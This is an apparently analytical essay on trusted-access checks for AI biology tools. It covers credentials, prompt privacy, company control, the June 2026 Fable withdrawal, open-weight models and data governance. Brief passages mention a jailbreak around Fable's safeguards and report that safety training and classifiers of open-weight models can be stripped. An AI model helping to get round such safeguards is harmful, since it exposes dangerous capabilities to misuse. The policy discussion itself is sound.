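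Some of the paper's authors work for bodies that help run the system, and they had no results from public use to report. They acknowledge that its main weakness is that the separation depends on institutional rules rather than mathematics, so a state with power over both agencies can identify anyone. They argue that having to compel two agencies at least leaves a record of the request.

A biology credential could copy this arrangement, with one body holding the vetting file and another holding the link to the AI account. That would protect researchers from a breach or a curious employee at either body. It would do little to protect a scientist from their own government unless the two bodies were in different countries, which would probably slow an urgent investigation.

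He and colleagues also discuss the European Union's identity wallet, which lets people choose which details to reveal each time they use it. A biology programme could accept something similar, but Anthropic's current check accepts only physical documents.

Choosing the issuer may be harder than building the software. Chew leaves the rules for trusting issuers to future work. Universities know their own scientists well but have little reason to vet outsiders. Governments have the authority to check documents, but some researchers need protection from governments. An independent international body would avoid some of these problems, but it would need funding, and companies would have to accept its judgements. If many companies accepted the same issuer, its mistakes would affect a researcher at all of them, as mistakes in a shared ban list would.

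Even a well-run credential leaves the research content exposed. KYR-Bio keeps prompts out of its own records, but an AI company would still receive them and could retain them under its monitoring rules. He and colleagues note that a persistent identifier links an agent's activity within a service over time, and a researcher's pseudonym would do the same. A month of a virologist's prompts might include a rare local virus, the district where the samples came from and part of a grant application. Only one or two groups in the world may fit that description, and a university email address on the account would reveal the researcher's name immediately. The company keeps the log so that it can connect suspicious requests over several weeks, which would be harder if it issued a new pseudonym for every session.

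## Control of biology tools by a few companies

Even a scientist who passes every check and trusts the company with the files may object that a company should not be making the decision. Ostrovsky (2026), in *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal*, an article for Time, asked whether private firms should choose who may use potentially dangerous models. The open-science version of this objection has four steps:

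1. A few companies own the strongest general AI models.
2. Trusted access lets those companies choose which scientists may use the models for advanced biology.
3. A scientist can do little about a refusal, and a government can change the rules overnight.
4. As biology comes to depend on these models, control over research passes to bodies that scientists do not govern.

People who agree on the second step want different things. Connor Leahy, US director of the campaign group ControlAI, pointed out in the same article, which Jaano Junction reprinted, that society doesn't let companies decide how much they may pollute drinking water. Leahy wants the government to decide. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, accused Anthropic of being "anti-science" after it limited Fable's help with AI research, according to Fortune (2026). The conflict of interest is easier to see in that dispute than in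 biology, because AI researchers include Anthropic's competitors.

In Cremieux's June 2026 guest post, *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist expresses distrust of both Anthropic and the government. The biologist mainly complains that Anthropic justifies its restrictions with tests of what its models can do in virology and genetics, but outsiders cannot see the data, the settings or the models' answers. The biologist therefore examined BioMysteryBench, a biology test that Anthropic does share, and reported several errors after about an hour. One question asked which human organ a dataset came from, although the genes were from a mouse.

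This is weak evidence about the secret tests, which the biologist admits could be fine. Anthropic also has a good reason not to publish a detailed list of dangerous virology tasks. But a scientist who is refused help has to trust the company's judgment of the danger, unless independent specialists can inspect the tests confidentially.

The fourth step needs some qualification, because scientists have never fully controlled access to their tools. Funders turn down projects, and DNA suppliers turn down orders. James Diggans, head of biosecurity at the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, told Time that chatbots' refusals of virus questions were frustrating but right. AI access is unusual because so few companies offer the strongest models. A scientist refused by one funder can usually try several others, and other scientists often review the application.

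### The withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later it announced that the US government had ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could comply only by suspending Fable for everyone, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reported that the company had 90 minutes to take down both Fable and Mythos. Amazon had told officials about a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, that exposed Fable's hacking abilities. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, according to a later issue of the newsletter.

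Biologists with ordinary subscriptions lost little biology help, since Fable was already sending almost all their questions to a weaker model. The few trusted organisations with Mythos 5 lost more. Any laboratory among them would have had to stop using it for nearly three weeks because of a hacking flaw, however carefully Anthropic had vetted its staff. This strongly supports the claim that a government can override a company's decisions about access.

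Some researchers concluded that they should not rely on one company. The Monexus (2026), a little-known news site, gave a second-hand account of a podcast in which David Friedberg, founder of the crop-genetics company Ohalo, said his team had lost access to Fable for gene-editing work. The team could accept the loss, switch to an American open-weight model or switch to a Chinese one. The site attributes the loss to Anthropic's own restrictions, not the government order.

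The anonymous biologist concluded that Anthropic had partly brought the order on itself. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons and asked for government powers to block dangerous models. The biologist feared that talking about biology in a similar way would lead to similar treatment, with worse consequences for medicine.

Axios described the choice as between companies with huge commercial incentives and governments that might decide in secret. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, told the outlet that the government's approach felt "very ad hoc". Clearer rules would help, and Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* relayed a report that Anthropic and the White House had started developing shared benchmarks for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Such benchmarks could make another sudden withdrawal less likely, but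 they would not give scientists any say in who gets access.

### A gatekeeper with its own laboratory

In September 2026 Anthropic confirmed to Reuters that it runs a biology laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, its head of life sciences, said the company did some experiments itself and others with partners, as most biotech companies do. A spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. In *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*, Deutscher (2026) quoted the company as saying it was not "competing with pharma and biotech companies", and took this to mean that it might license its discoveries to drug companies instead of selling medicines.

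Anthropic does look for drugs, though. In June it announced that it would work on the early stages of developing treatments for diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable, partly to learn how to build better tools for the industry, The Decoder reported. It had begun by late October, and Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) mentions programmes for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy.

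The statement about competition may well be true of large drug companies, but it is less reassuring for everyone else. University groups, patient charities and small biotech firms often work on diseases that large companies neglect. They could be pursuing the same targets as Anthropic, and they may have to tell Anthropic what they are working on to get its best model. A company in Anthropic's position could learn that a rival was close to a result. It could also delay the rival's application, and it would be very hard to prove that the delay was deliberate.

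There is no public evidence that Anthropic has done either, and it has a strong commercial reason not to. It sells to Roche's Genentech, Bristol Myers Squibb and Novo Nordisk, and a proven case of spying on customers could cost it far more than a rare-disease programme would earn. Even so, two people familiar with Anthropic's biology work told Reuters that the company faced a trust problem, and The Information's *Why Biotech and Banks Fear Handing Anthropic Their Data* reported that many businesses are wary of trusting the major AI developers.

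Commercial pressure best protects big customers, who can negotiate or leave, and does little for a small laboratory whose application Anthropic never approved. Anthropic already lets only a small group of approved reviewers open users' conversations. If Anthropic published a rule keeping its own laboratory staff out of that group and away from applications, this would remove much of the worry with few drawbacks.

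### Who builds the specialised tools

The first step of the argument is true of general models such as Fable and GPT-6, but much less true of biological AI tools. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, compiled a database of 1,196 biology models released since September 2024 and found that universities produced the vast majority of the publicly documented ones. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio commissioned the work.

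Most of these models come with few restrictions. About 58% have public code for running them, 46% have public training data and 23% have downloadable weights, the files that contain what the model has learned. Only 3.8% are available solely through a developer-controlled interface. A virologist whom OpenAI turns away can therefore still use a lot of specialised software. However, these categories overlap, and public code without the weights is of limited use to a laboratory that can't afford to retrain the model.

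Companies are far more prominent among the 72 models that Epoch AI classed as notable, which include the leading general models. The database probably understates industry's share of the rest, because drug companies rarely publish the models they build for their own use. Epoch AI also had information on institutions and countries for only about 72% of the models.

University researchers often start from a company's work. Of the 253 models that developers adapted from an existing one, 58 build on ESM-2, a protein model that Meta released openly. Dependence on a company is much less of a problem when the company has given up the power to withdraw its tool. Meta cannot take back the copies of ESM-2 that laboratories have already downloaded, whereas Anthropic could quickly switch off Mythos.

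The concern that a few companies will control biology tools depends mostly on a prediction about how biologists will work. These companies will control access to only part of that work if biologists go on using specialised tools directly, but to much more of it if biologists increasingly ask a general model to choose the tools, run them and interpret the results.

### Open-weight models and the value of delay

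Supporters and critics disagree most sharply about whether the checks provide enough security when anyone can download a capable model. Developers have little control over such a model once it is public. According to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), people can often undo its safety training cheaply by training it further, and can often remove its safety classifiers.

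Open-weight models have historically trailed closed models by three to seven months, according to an Epoch AI estimate that the Time article cited in April 2026. The estimate is for AI models in general, and the gap in biology may differ.

If that trend has held, an open-weight model as capable as Fable 5 would have arrived by early September 2026 with a three-month gap, or would arrive by early January 2027 with a seven-month gap. The checks' protection against that level of ability has therefore ended or will probably end soon, unless open models lag further behind in biology than in other fields.

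Critics conclude that the checks achieve little. The anonymous biologist argues that, because of Chinese models, regulation can delay access to frontier capabilities by less than a year. In a June essay quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier similarly estimated that open models were less than a year behind. Critics also argue that refusals push honest scientists towards models that nobody monitors, and Friedberg's account shows that at least one company considered switching.

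When honest scientists switch to an open model, the main loss is to science, if that model is worse. There may also be a smaller loss to security, because an attacker using an open model stands out less when many legitimate laboratories use one too. Nobody has published a count of biologists who have switched because of a refusal, so the size of either effect is unclear.

Supporters reply that even a short delay helps, because governments and companies can use the time to improve screening of DNA orders or prepare vaccines. The restrictions might also lengthen the delay. As the Time article noted, some open-model developers train on the answers of leading closed models, and they cannot copy answers that the restrictions keep from them.

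The value of the delay depends on how the danger grows. There may be a threshold above which any model can guide a determined amateur through making a dangerous virus. In that case, checks on closed models delay the danger once, by a few months, and are worth much less after an open model crosses the threshold. If each generation of models instead makes an attack somewhat easier, the checks keep attackers a few months behind indefinitely. The trial with novices cannot show which is true, because it tested only the models of mid-2025.

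Supporters also argue that identity checks make misuse traceable. Someone who misuses a vetted account leaves a name and a record, which can help investigators and may put off people who fear being caught. But a careful attacker will use an open model to avoid being traced. Identity checks should therefore work best against impulsive or poorly informed people, and against researchers who turn to misuse after the company has approved them. They are much weaker against a patient attacker who can run an open model.

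The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) warns that AI agents able to recreate restricted biological AI tools from limited public information could undermine managed access.

Checks on users can delay the spread of a capability and sometimes provide evidence, but they cannot contain it for long. These benefits justify light checks on most advanced biology help. Heavy checks that exclude many honest scientists need a stronger justification, such as evidence that closed models are much more capable than open ones in the most dangerous parts of biology.

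### Restricting dangerous data instead

Another approach is to control the data that goes into the models. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, propose restricting access to a narrow set of pathogen data that AI could make especially dangerous, while keeping almost all other biological data open. Governments, research funders and other organisations would impose the restrictions, and governments would review them regularly.

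Withholding hazardous data could work well for specialised tools. Epoch AI judges that progress in biological AI depends more on the amount and quality of data than on computing power, so withholding the right data could hold back a dangerous tool. Leaving such data out of training could also make open release safer. The AI Security Institute tested protein models whose developers had done this, and found that it weakened the targeted abilities without doing much harm to the others. Further training may restore those abilities, but it requires suitable data, which is a good reason to restrict access to the data as well as leave it out of training.

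The proposal would mainly protect new data, such as the results of experiments on what makes a virus spread, because nobody can recall sequences that people have already downloaded. It would also have less effect on general models, which learn much of their biology from published papers.

It answers the concentration objection fairly well, because public bodies would make the decisions and most biologists would never need a company's approval to build or use a specialised tool. It only partly answers the equity objection. A plant geneticist in a lower-income country would face no check, but a virologist there would still have to persuade someone that the work was legitimate, and could even need permission to use data that local laboratories had collected on a virus. If the people who control the data rely on institutional reputation or lists of barred countries, the burden will be much the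 same as under trusted access, though it will fall on far fewer people.

### Outside vetting, refusal figures and appeals

An independent vetting body could review applicants for several AI companies, perhaps by issuing a portable credential. This would remove the conflict of interest from Anthropic's laboratory, since the company would not need to see a rival's research plans. Scientists, including some from lower-income countries, could sit on the body's board, which would address the complaint that they have no say. Such a body could not have prevented the June withdrawal, because a government can override it as easily as it can override a company.

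The DNA industry offers a partial precedent. In 2010 the US government set a voluntary standard, which companies applied, for screening DNA customers and the sequences they order. Edward You, who represented the FBI in that work, recalls in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that the group was good at listing dangerous sequences but did much less to work out customers' intentions. An outside body for AI would have the same difficulty judging people, so it would need staff who know how laboratories in different countries operate.

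OpenAI and Anthropic have not given the decision to such a body in the programmes they have described. The US government's part in Anthropic's programme provides an outside check on the company, but it does not help a foreign scientist who fears that the US government will refuse them.

Publishing refusal figures would be easier. Useful figures would have to show applications, approvals and waiting times by country and type of institution, and how many people abandoned an application. The companies could group small countries so that nobody could identify an applicant. Neither company includes such figures in its programme documents. Publishing them would carry little security risk, because knowing that a company refused, say, 12% of applicants from one region would not help anyone get past the checks.

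Companies have come closer to adopting appeals than any other remedy. Anthropic lets users appeal account bans, but it decides those appeals itself. Its invitation to life scientists does not describe an appeal for rejected applicants. OpenAI's biology terms let the company suspend access at its sole discretion.

A fair appeal would give the applicant a reason, a deadline and a reviewer who had not made the first decision. Companies may reasonably worry that attackers would use detailed reasons to learn how to pass the checks. A company could instead give a general reason, such as an unconfirmed employer or inadequate biosafety paperwork, without revealing which signals raised suspicion. An honest applicant could then often fix the problem.
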